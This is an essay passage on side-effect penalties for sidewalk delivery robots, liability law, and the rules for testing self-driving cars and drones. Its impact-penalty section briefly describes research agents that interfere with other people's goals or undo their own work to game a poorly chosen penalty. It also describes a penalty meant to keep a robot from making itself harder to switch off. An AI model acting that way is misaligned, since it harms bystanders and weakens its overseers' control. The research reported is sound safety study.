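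Suppose a parked bicycle half blocks the delivery robot's way. The robot can knock it over, ease it half a metre along the wall, or go back and take another street. The delivery earns 10 points, minus a deduction for lost time, so the three options score 10, 9 and 6 points respectively. Without a penalty, the robot knocks the bicycle over because that option scores highest.

One way to define *d* is as a loss of reachable states. A state is reachable if the robot could still bring it about. Krakovna and colleagues take the average loss of reachability over all possible states:

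*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states *x*, and *R*(*b*, *x*) is how easily the robot can reach *x* from *b*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the bicycle has only four possible positions: upright where its owner left it, upright half a metre along, lying clear of the path, or lying across it. While the bicycle is upright, the robot can push it into any of the four. The robot has no arms to lift the bicycle, so once it falls, the robot can reach only the two lying positions. The robot has lost two of the four positions, so *d* is 0.5.

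| Robot's choice | Task reward | Loss of reachable states | Total if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock the bicycle over | 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Ease it along the wall | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Take another street | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With any β above 2, the robot gently moves the bicycle aside. The owner might still object to a stranger's robot handling her bicycle, but moving it adds no penalty under this measure because the robot could put it back.

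A simpler measure would check only whether the robot can restore the baseline exactly. The penalty would then reach its maximum as soon as one bicycle fell, so the robot could knock over the other nine in the row without adding to it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures changes in the robot's ability to achieve other goals. The algorithm takes a set of goals unrelated to the task and estimates how well the robot could achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty depends on the total difference. If the goals were to visit the bakery, return to the depot and have the bicycle upright, knocking the bicycle over would prevent the robot from achieving the third but not affect the other two. The goals don't have to be well chosen. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop a program from pushing a crate into a corner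 where it would be stuck. The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, partly to discourage a robot from making itself harder to switch off.

### What other people can still do

Both measures are poor at preventing obstruction because they concern the robot's own abilities. A robot parked on a curb ramp can drive off at any moment, so it has lost no options, and its penalty can be zero however long Ackerman waits in the road.

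*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that maximises the sum of its own reward and the rewards it expects other people to get, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient". Suppose moving off a ramp would delay the robot by 20 seconds, while staying would delay a wheelchair user by 60. If both coefficients are 1, the robot moves. If hers is only 0.2, her delay counts as 12 seconds and the robot stays. A company that used this method would have to decide how much weight to give a stranger's time compared with its own, and could give paying customers a higher coefficient.

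Adding up everyone's rewards can also favor harming one person to benefit many. A route that saves 30 walkers three seconds each but delays a wheelchair user by a minute still saves 30 seconds overall. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a variant based only on whoever would be worst off. Under that variant, the robot would not take the route if the wheelchair user was already the slowest person there.

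Their basic version measures only what other people can do after the robot has finished, so a robot that blocked a ramp for five minutes and then left would incur no penalty. They also describe a version for people who are active at the same time as the robot, which is the one needed on a sidewalk. In both versions, the robot has to infer what people are trying to do, and it may have little evidence of where a woman waiting at the curb wants to go.

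### How a bad baseline causes bad behaviour

A sensible measure of change can still go wrong if the robot compares the street with the wrong baseline, such as the street as it was when the robot arrived. When the owner of a parked bicycle rides it away, the robot can no longer bring about any state in which the bicycle is there, and it is penalized for this. It can avoid the penalty by stopping her from leaving. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the program took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

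The baseline could instead be the street as it would have been if the robot had done nothing from the start. The penalty then gives the robot no reason to stop the owner from leaving, since she would have left anyway. But suppose the city rewards the robot for clearing fallen bicycles off the sidewalk. Without the robot, the bicycle would still be lying there, so under some versions of the penalty the robot gains by pushing it back after collecting the reward. In a similar test, a program rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be smashed.

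Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot then receives one penalty for each change, and in their tests it neither interfered nor undid its own work. It is hard to decide what counts as doing nothing. If it means continuing at 1.5 m/s toward the bicycle, the collision is part of the baseline and carries no penalty. If it means stopping, the robot is never penalized for stopping, even when it blocks a curb ramp.

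All these tests took place in small grid worlds. A street with 20 movable objects, each with ten possible positions, has 10²⁰ arrangements, so a real robot would have to estimate reachability from a sample of them. The penalty's weight is also hard to set. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty, a problem that a cost budget is meant to solve. *RLVP* (2026) found that programs trained with a penalty but no reward for the task never completed it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight during operation to keep the rate of violations within a limit.

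*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which tested software agents, gives some idea of what a penalty can achieve. The agents received requests for favours, some of which would harm another team. That team was absent, much as bystanders are when a company designs its robot. A penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%.

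### How far people go out of their way

*SACSoN*, the 2023 project whose robot sought out office workers, measured disturbance to people directly. A network predicts the path a pedestrian would take if the robot stopped and gave way, and the path she would take if the robot carried out its plan. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two:

*J* = (1/8) × Σ (*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)²

Over the next eight steps, *g*ᵢ is her predicted position at step *i* if the robot stops, and *h*ᵢ is her predicted position if it keeps going. A plan that shifts her by 10 cm throughout scores 0.01, while one that shifts her by 40 cm scores 0.16, so one big detour is penalized more than several small ones. A second penalty applies when the robot comes within 45 cm of her, which the researchers set as the limit of her personal space.

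The robot covered about 58 km in three university buildings. For half of the data, the researchers used the objective that encouraged encounters. In a controlled comparison, it brought the robot's average distance from people down from 2.67 m to 2.43 m. The resulting data reduced the network's prediction error by about 15%. The researchers then ran each of three policies 15 times among people whom they had asked to walk around the robot:

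| Policy | Reached its goal | Collisions with pedestrians | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, without the new penalties | 80% | 20 | 85 s |
| New penalties, ordinary data | 67% | 8 | 85 s |
| New penalties, encounter-seeking data | 100% | 1 | 58 s |

The extra encounters apparently made a real difference, which is the best argument for having imposed them on the office workers. But the researchers added the two penalties together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from measuring people's detours.

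The measure also misses obstruction because it compares the robot's plan with a stationary robot, so a robot that stays parked across a doorway gets a perfect score of zero. The researchers mention comparing the plan with no robot at all, which would fix this. They also trained only on the nearest moving pedestrian, which excludes people who are staying still, such as someone waiting in a wheelchair.

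The same group later let a robot learn on the spot in *SELFI*. Other recent work has mostly avoided predicting people's detours. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) uses an image-interpreting model to choose a polite path, and reports how long the robot spends in people's personal space. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) altered a robot's movements in videos but left the people's movements unchanged, because the researchers couldn't predict how people would respond. Disabled pedestrians are still largely missing from this research. *PopNavShift* (2026) tests robots on simulated crowds with varied behaviour, but represents every pedestrian as a disk. It doesn't model the shape of other devices or of wheelchairs, which are longer than they are wide and can't sidestep.

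### Proving that somebody was at fault

When a robot harms a bystander, her usual claim is negligence. She has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. A damaged bus shelter is a fairly easy case, because a court may infer carelessness from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without it. The claim is harder for someone who finds her bicycle lying on the ground, because she may not know that a robot was there.

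Learned behaviour makes fault harder to prove, but how much harder depends on the kind of learning. If the company is only recording data while a remote driver controls the robot, and the driver hits the bicycle, the driver was careless, and an employer generally pays for damage its employees carelessly cause. If the robot was running a policy retrained on fleet logs, nobody wrote the rule that made it hit the bicycle. The bicycle's owner would have to show that the company tested or supervised the policy badly. The company holds the test records and may have replaced the policy several times before the case reaches court.

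Her case could be easier if the robot was exploring on the spot, because she can criticise the company's decision to let it try uncertain actions next to other people's belongings and doesn't have to explain what went on inside the network. Commercial sidewalk fleets aren't known to explore this way, so ordinary driving probably caused the incidents described above.

Someone who was only blocked has a much weaker claim, since courts rarely compensate people for lost time or a fright alone. Disability law may help instead. A US federal appeals court held in 2002 that the Americans with Disabilities Act covers a city's sidewalks, so a city that lets robots obstruct them could face a lawsuit. The court might order the city to keep sidewalk ramps clear, but the robot company wouldn't necessarily pay anything.

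### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's revised directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It fits learning robots much better than the 1985 version did, because it treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control.

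The directive also makes defects easier to prove, which helps claimants who can't inspect a neural network. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

But the rules cover only certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, damaged property and lost data. They exclude property used only for professional purposes, so a commuter could claim for her bicycle, but a full-time courier probably couldn't, and neither could the owner of a bus shelter. Being stuck in the road doesn't count as damage. In many countries the company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence is tempting for the maker of a robot that learned something unexpected. In 2025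 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

### Strict liability, insurance or a fund

Lawmakers could spare bystanders from having to prove fault by making operators strictly liable for whatever their robots damage. California already holds dog owners strictly liable for bites in public places, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Dogs are quite a good comparison, because their behaviour is also partly learned and their owners can't fully predict it. Under strict liability, the owner of a damaged bicycle would still have to prove that a robot knocked it over, and whose robot it was.

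Compulsory insurance covers claims that a start-up may have no money to pay, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. The EU requires motor insurance for vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, and for vehicles heavier than 25 kg that can exceed 14 km/h. The delivery robot weighs 40 kg but has a top speed of 5.4 km/h, so it falls outside the rule. Florida requires sidewalk robot operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability cover, which would pay for a damaged bicycle but perhaps not for a serious head injury.

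A no-fault fund would pay the injured person without a lawsuit and could cover cases where nobody knows which company's robot was responsible. New Zealand has such a scheme for accidental injuries in general, although people mostly give up the right to sue in return, and it doesn't cover damaged property. A fund for robots needn't be expensive. If a million deliveries led to 200 damaged belongings at $300 each and three injuries at $50,000 each, the claims would total $210,000, or 21 cents a delivery.

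Careful companies could end up subsidising careless ones, so each company's contributions to the fund should rise with the claims against it. The fund's records would also provide a reasonably complete count of the harm each fleet does, which is currently missing.

For bystanders, the best arrangement is probably strict liability backed by compulsory insurance, with a fund to compensate people harmed by unidentified robots. Companies can fairly object that this treats a slow 40 kg robot more harshly than a cyclist, who usually pays only if at fault. But a cyclist isn't using strangers' streets to collect training data, and a company can spread the cost over its deliveries. None of these measures would do much for a wheelchair user who was delayed but not hurt, unless lawmakers set a fixed payment for being blocked.

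### Charging robots for the sidewalk

Cities can also make companies pay for the space they use. In May 2026, the Philadelphia councilmember Jeffery Young proposed a surcharge of $1,000 on each delivery by a sidewalk robot (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), as part of a package that also addresses safety and liability (Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Broad Street Brief*, 2026). The city's proposed tax on retail deliveries in general is 25 cents an order (City of Philadelphia's *Delivery Tax*). Ouellette (2026) argues in *Ten years after Philly killed hitchBOT, the robots are back* that the surcharge would amount to a ban. This is surely right, and a council that wants a ban could adopt one openly.

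Ouellette prefers the model in West Hollywood, where companies pay fees for operating robots and share $4 of advertising revenue per robot per day, or 40 cents a delivery for a robot that makes ten deliveries a day. The money goes toward making sidewalks more accessible, and Tu cites an estimate of $40,000 to $80,000 a year. In Los Angeles, the city added three curb ramps after Coco's routing data showed where missing ramps cut off wheelchair users as well as robots.

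A repaired sidewalk is useful to everyone, but a flat fee gives a company no reason to keep its robots off the ramps, because the fee is the same whether or not they block anyone. West Hollywood's contract also includes penalties for violating disability access rules. These work much like the weight β in the robot's reward formula and have the same weakness. If a penalty is smaller than the cost of sending robots by another route, the company can pay it and keep using the same route.

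## Rules for testing self-driving vehicles on public roads

To test a self-driving car in San Francisco, a company needs a state permit, proof that it can pay $5 million in damages, and a written argument that the car is reasonably safe. It does not need the city's agreement. Regulators have more experience with these road tests than with tests of any other unfinished robot around the public. Companies generally retrain the software on the fleet's logs rather than letting the cars experiment on the road.

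### Three stages in California

California has let companies test with a human in the driver's seat since 2014 and without one since 2018. On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted longer and mostly stricter rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages:

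| Stage | Miles a light vehicle needs first | Miles a heavy vehicle needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | none | none |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the testing rules. Before the first stage, the company has to test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. This is a mild version of van de Poel's demand to exhaust other ways of learning first, since the company itself judges when the vehicles are ready. Safety drivers must have held a licence for three years, with no at-fault injury crash in that time and no drunk-driving conviction in the last ten years. The company can't charge passengers during either test stage.

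Fifty thousand miles without a death is almost no evidence about the risk of death, but the DMV can examine the failures and collisions recorded over that distance. The company must also describe its safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of injury. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case.

Once testing begins, the company reports its mileage, system failures, hard braking and any driverless cars that get stuck in traffic every month. Since July 2026, police officers who see a car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car endangered someone. Emergency officials can declare an exclusion zone, and the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. If something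 goes wrong, the DMV can reduce the fleet's size, area or hours, or require a human in the car again. It can suspend the permit after 15 days' notice, or immediately if the danger is imminent.

Some of California's rules are weaker than they look. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that a notice of noncompliance carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine. A company with a driverless permit must also apply to modify it before making any of seven changes, such as moving to a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph, but the list doesn't include new driving software. The DMV had proposed requiring companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the idea after hearing that "material" was unclear and that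 the work would burden the industry, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules. A car can therefore drive quite differently from the one the DMV approved, at least until the permit comes up for renewal after two years.

### What the rules give people outside the car

The rules give some help to a pedestrian hit by a test car. The company must be able to pay damages, and a recorder in the car must save the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before the collision, which the company must keep for three years. Someone who was frightened but not hit can complain to the DMV, which may demand an explanation from the company based on a credible report from the public.

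The rules do much less to inform pedestrians or protect their privacy. They define personal information as data about a vehicle's owner, lessee or passengers. The rules require companies to tell passengers what they collect, but not pedestrians, although the cars film far more pedestrians than passengers. General privacy law still applies to pedestrians. The DMV also dropped a plan to require a light, visible from outside, that shows when the software is driving. The adopted rules require one only inside the cabin.

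San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected to that change because firefighters had found five or six driverless cars stopped close to an overturned vehicle and couldn't tell whether the cars would move. It also pointed out that companies have to report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, and San Francisco has almost none apart from freeways. The DMV adopted the rule even though it leaves out most of the streets where a car might brake hard for a pedestrian.

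### From coordinating with cities to notifying them

In March 2017 the California DMV proposed that companies coordinate driverless tests with local authorities. Manufacturers complained that they would have to deal with hundreds of local governments, and that nobody had explained what coordination meant. The RSI Coalition (2017), a group of think tanks, argued that the DMV had no power to require it. Several cities wanted the right to refuse tests. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), the agency replaced coordination with written notification in the final rules, which took effect in April 2018, and told the cities that state law leaves the approval of tests to the DMV alone.

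The 2026 rules still require only notification. The company must give the local authority a list of the roads it will use, the starting date, the days and times, the number and types of vehicles, and a contact person. A city could publish these details so that residents know when to expect the cars. But the duty covers only driverless tests, so a company can begin testing with a safety driver, when its software is least proven, without telling the city.

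Whether this counts as collective authorisation depends on which community has to give permission. California's legislature passed a law on self-driving vehicles in 2012 and put the DMV in charge of approving tests, which would probably satisfy Steel. Van de Poel also wants the people affected to have influence over the experiment, and most of the testing and deployment has taken place in San Francisco. In January 2023 the city's county transport authority, citing 911 calls about stopped cars and erratic driving, asked another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. In August the commission let Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, run a paid service around the clock.

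A good argument against giving every city a veto is that each would prefer companies to make their mistakes somewhere else, and if every city refused, nobody would get safer cars. It would be better for the DMV to consult the city before each stage, answer the city's objections in public, and let the city keep test cars off particular streets for a limited time. The emergency zones show that companies can obey local restrictions at two minutes' notice, though officials can declare these zones only in an emergency.

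### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Arizona had far lighter rules than California when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental software, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

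| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
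| 0.02 | Vasquez takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added a one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, and the car travelled about 19 metres during that delay. After the delay, the software still did not brake as hard as it could, because Uber relied on the driver to handle emergencies. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17.

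Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but found that Uber had made it likely. In late 2017 the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but Uber rarely checked the footage, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The investigators also blamed Arizona for insufficient oversight, and Herzberg for crossing where she did. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

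The crash changed Uber's practice more than it changed the law. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests. Uber put a second person back in its cars, monitored the drivers in real time, left Volvo's braking system on and removed the delay. In a simulation, the revised software began braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The investigators asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to require companies to submit safety assessments and to review them, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary. California had already dropped a similar requirement from its draft rules to match federal policy. In 2026 it made a safety case compulsory, which came close to what the investigators had wanted.

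The 2026 rules do not fully address the problem of bored safety drivers. Watching a car that nearly always drives well is hard, and a clean licence does little to make it easier. The rules require safety drivers to receive training and monitor the road, but they don't require a second person or a camera whose footage somebody checks.

### The Cruise collision

By August 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had blocked emergency crews in San Francisco and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

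On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in the city, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. According to engineers Cruise later hired, the software had mistaken the collision for a blow to the side of the car, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

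Cruise met the DMV, NHTSA and other officials the next day. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that over 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to play the full video at the meetings instead of describing what happened, but poor internet connections probably interrupted it at some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this, but its written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The law firm found no deliberate plan to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

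On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. It paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. Losing the permits mattered far more than these sums, which were trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding it late in 2024. The injured woman reportedly received at least $8 million, more than the $5 million California requires companies to have available.

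The California State Assembly briefing notes that the DMV can now make a company shrink its fleet or operating area, as Cruise had agreed to do voluntarily. A regulator that can act in small steps will probably act sooner. The DMV can also now suspend a company that does not answer its questions in the time and manner it specifies. But the rule on recorders still covers only the 30 seconds before a collision, and in the Cruise collision the worst part came after the first impact. A draft of the 2018 deployment rules would have required at least five more seconds of data afterwards, but the DMV removed that requirement to match the wording of state law. Cruise had the full video anyway, but another company might not.

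### Britain, Texas and the federal government

Britain allows trials on any public road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured, and if a driver or remote operator is ready to take control. No special permit is needed. Under the government's code of practice, a company should prepare a safety case, publish a version of it, and talk to local authorities and emergency services. The code isn't law, but ignoring it could count against a company in court.

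The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system for finished self-driving vehicles, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027. The vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver's. A regulated company that gives false safety information or withholds it commits a crime, which is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. The act also gives local government a power that California's cities requested but didn't get. A company needs the local taxi licensing authority's consent to run a passenger service resembling a taxi, even as a trial. The consent rule leaves a gap for bystanders, because a test car without passengers poses the same danger to them but doesn't need this consent.

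Texas has been more permissive. In 2017 it barred cities from regulating self-driving vehicles, and for years companies needed no special permit to operate there. A 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial vehicles with no human driver, but companies get it largely by certifying that their vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the system fails. Texas sets no minimum test mileage. Companies favour this approach. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California has lost considerable ground in self-driving trucks to Texas and Arizona.

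Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These figures mainly reflect where the cars drive, so judging whether the stricter state is safer would also require the mileage in each state.

The federal government regulates vehicles and mostly leaves their operation to the states. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect emerges later. No federal agency has to approve a road test before it starts. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, including those in which a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. In 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a policy of removing regulatory barriers, and NHTSA relaxed the reporting rule, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. If NHTSA ends this requirement, companies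 in California must keep filing reports in the same form with the state's DMV.

### Customers as test drivers

Tesla has used its customers as test drivers. In October 2020 it began giving selected owners a trial version of software called Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes on city streets while the owner watches. About a year later Tesla began admitting other owners who had high scores for careful driving, and in November 2022 it opened the trial to every North American buyer. In February 2023 Tesla recalled the software, which was by then in more than 360,000 cars, because it could behave unsafely at intersections. Tesla replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised" in 2024, but it still uses data from customers' cars to improve the software.

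Like other developers, Tesla retrains its software on its fleet's logs, but the people supervising each new release are customers who have paid for it and accepted Tesla's terms. People crossing in front of the cars have not agreed to any terms. In November 2023, a Tesla using the software while driving into low sun killed a 71-year-old woman who had stopped to help after an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the software performs in poor visibility. In October 2025 it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, into whether the software breaks traffic laws.

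Tesla can correctly argue that its drivers risk their own lives, which gives them a strong reason to pay attention, and that a huge fleet finds rare dangers faster than a few hundred test cars. But Vasquez was trained and paid to watch the road, and she still looked away. An untrained owner driving home from work probably wouldn't do better.

California has treated Tesla's driving software as driver assistance, because a human remains responsible for the driving, and so has not required a testing permit. The state's 2026 definition of an autonomous vehicle also covers vehicles "designed with the goal" of driving themselves, whether or not somebody is watching, which might describe Tesla's cars. If the DMV applied that definition to them, only trained drivers whom Tesla had registered could test the software. So far, the DMV has acted against Tesla's advertising instead. In December 2025 it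 adopted a judge's finding that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled customers. That may help owners understand what they bought, but it does not give pedestrians any say in the testing.

### Who should see the data

If people on the street bear the risk of a test, they have a reasonable claim to know how it went. There is also a practical reason to share this information. Other companies might have checked their own cars for Uber's one-second delay if they had known about it, and researchers such as Teoh and colleagues can't calculate a company's crash rate without its mileage.

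California used to be unusually open about these tests. It published collision reports and each company's report on its disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over or the software switched itself off for safety. The 2026 rules abolish disengagement reports, and companies must now report only takeovers that follow a system failure. The California DMV reasoned that the old reports also included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The argument has merit, because a company that wants a low count can tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which could endanger pedestrians.

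The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency saw a shift away from public data. It had asked for mileage by county and large city to help the California DMV assess safety in different driving environments, but the DMV adopted only totals for each vehicle. Companies can black out what they consider confidential in their applications before anyone outside the DMV sees them. When motoring clubs asked for the reasons behind permit decisions, the DMV replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* on driverless testing that it reviews all applications thoroughly.

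Companies object to sharing their data, saying it is expensive to collect and would help competitors. They are right to withhold raw video, but the better reason is that publishing it would expose the people whom sharing is supposed to benefit. Those people have little use for hours of footage, but they need to know how far the cars drove on their streets, whom the cars hit or nearly hit, which software was running, and what the company changed afterwards. None of this reveals how the software works. The DMV should publish this information for every test, after removing the details of injured people.

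### What would work on a sidewalk

Several of these protections would suit the 40 kg delivery robot with little change, including testing on a closed site first, compulsory insurance, a safety case, and restrictions that a regulator can tighten in steps. Exclusion zones would be easy to enforce because the company can already send its robots new routes.

Other rules depend on a number plate or a safety driver, which a sidewalk robot doesn't have. A notice of noncompliance identifies the car by its plate, so each robot would need a large number on every side. Someone who can't read the number should be able to complain by giving the time and place, because the company knows where its robots were. During early tests, an attendant walking alongside the robot would replace the safety driver, since one person watching ten robots on a screen would be a poor substitute. The company would have to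 check that attendants weren't looking at their phones.

The thresholds would also need to change. At 1.5 m/s, a robot takes about 14,900 hours to cover 50,000 miles, so it would be more sensible to count hours among pedestrians or people passed. California counts braking as hard only if the car loses at least 3 m/s, which is twice the robot's top speed, so the robot would never have any hard braking to report. It should report sudden stops close to people instead.

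During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. California now requires self-driving car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The rule for sidewalk robots should be stricter and cover calls from anyone, because the person who most needs an answer may be a wheelchair user waiting in the road while a robot blocks the ramp.

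The list of changes that need new approval also has to be longer. If a sidewalk regulator copied California's list of seven, the company could cut its robots' minimum distance from 80 to 60 cm, or let the robots start experimenting with that distance, without applying for approval. Both changes should require a new application, because they alter the risk to pedestrians more than a new delivery area would.

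## Rules for flying drones over people

Drone regulators distinguish people who take part in a flight from everyone else and limit what a drone may do near those not taking part, whereas California's rules for test cars treat a pedestrian the same way whether or not she has agreed to the test. The limits on drones mostly don't depend on why the drone is flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, makes no distinction by purpose in its main drone rules, so a flight that collects training data has to meet the same conditions as one that photographs a roof.

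### Who counts as taking part

The European Union's term for a bystander is an "uninvolved person". According to EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, this is someone who isn't participating in the flight or doesn't know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. To become involved, a person has to do three things:

- agree explicitly, for example to the drone flying over her
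- receive instructions and precautions for an emergency
- not be busy with anything else, so that she can keep track of the drone

The last condition is unusual for a consent rule. A patient who consents to an operation doesn't have to watch the surgeon, but an involved person has to watch the drone because they may need to move out of its way if it falls. Spectators at a concert therefore usually count as uninvolved, because they are watching the band. The man with the shopping would fail all three conditions, even if he had walked past a sign.

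The American category of participants is narrower than the European one. The FAA has long exempted flights over people "directly participating" in the operation, but this means only the pilot, anyone else at the controls, and others needed for the flight's safety. An actor who has agreed to a drone overhead and rehearsed the scene could count as "involved" in Europe, but she isn't a direct participant in the United States. The American rule also covers very brief flights over people. According to Rupprecht Law, a website on drone law, passing over any part of a person counts, even the toes of someone lying on a beach.

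Neither system lets people outside the operation veto flights over them. In Europe, for example, a very light drone may fly over someone who hasn't agreed to it.

### Four American categories

Until 2021, an American operator needed a waiver to fly over anyone who wasn't a direct participant, under a roof or in a parked vehicle. FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) replaced most of those waivers with four categories:

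| Category | What the drone must satisfy | Flight over crowds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs at most 0.55 lb (250 g) | No lingering unless it broadcasts its identity |
| 2 | Injures less than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds | No lingering unless it broadcasts its identity |
| 3 | Injures less than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds | Banned |
| 4 | Has an FAA airworthiness certificate | No lingering unless it broadcasts its identity |

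Under FAA rules, drones in the first three categories can't have exposed blades that would cut skin. A Category 3 drone may pass over a pedestrian but not hover or circle above them, except at a closed site where everyone has been notified that drones may fly overhead. EASA would require explicit consent at such a site, not just notice.

A foot-pound is the energy needed to lift one pound by one foot, or about 1.36 joules, so the two limits are about 15 and 34 joules. A rigid object weighing 1 kg reaches 15 joules after falling 1.5 m, and 34 joules after 3.5 m. The limits apply to the severity of the injury, not the drone's own energy, so a manufacturer can qualify a heavier or faster drone by making it crumple on impact.

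Category 1 has no impact test. A 250 g drone flying at 15 m/s carries 28 joules, nearly twice the Category 2 limit, although it would probably transfer only part of that to the person it hit. The FAA considered the risk low enough to rely on weight, which a pilot can check on a kitchen scale.

The FAA also relied on its experience with waivers. Between 2016 and September 2020 it issued 175 for flights over people, and no holder reported an injury on the ground or more than $500 of damage. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the FAA counted waivers instead of flights. If each holder had flown once, the injury rate could still be as high as about 1 in 58 flights, by the rule of three.

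New York City asked for a say in future waivers for drone flights over its streets. The FAA refused, calling the request outside the scope of the rule.

### Forty-five joules on the sidewalk

At full speed, the 40 kg delivery robot has 45 joules of kinetic energy, three times the Category 2 figure of 15 joules and a third more than the Category 3 figure of 34 joules. It would have to slow to 0.86 m/s to reach the Category 2 figure, or to 1.3 m/s to reach the Category 3 figure.

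This comparison covers only energy. A 1 kg drone with 45 joules is moving at 9.5 m/s and can concentrate its force on a small area of the skull. The robot hits a shin at walking pace, but with more than six times the drone's momentum. If each machine moved together with a 70 kg adult after the collision, the robot would set the adult moving at about 0.55 m/s and the drone at 0.13 m/s.

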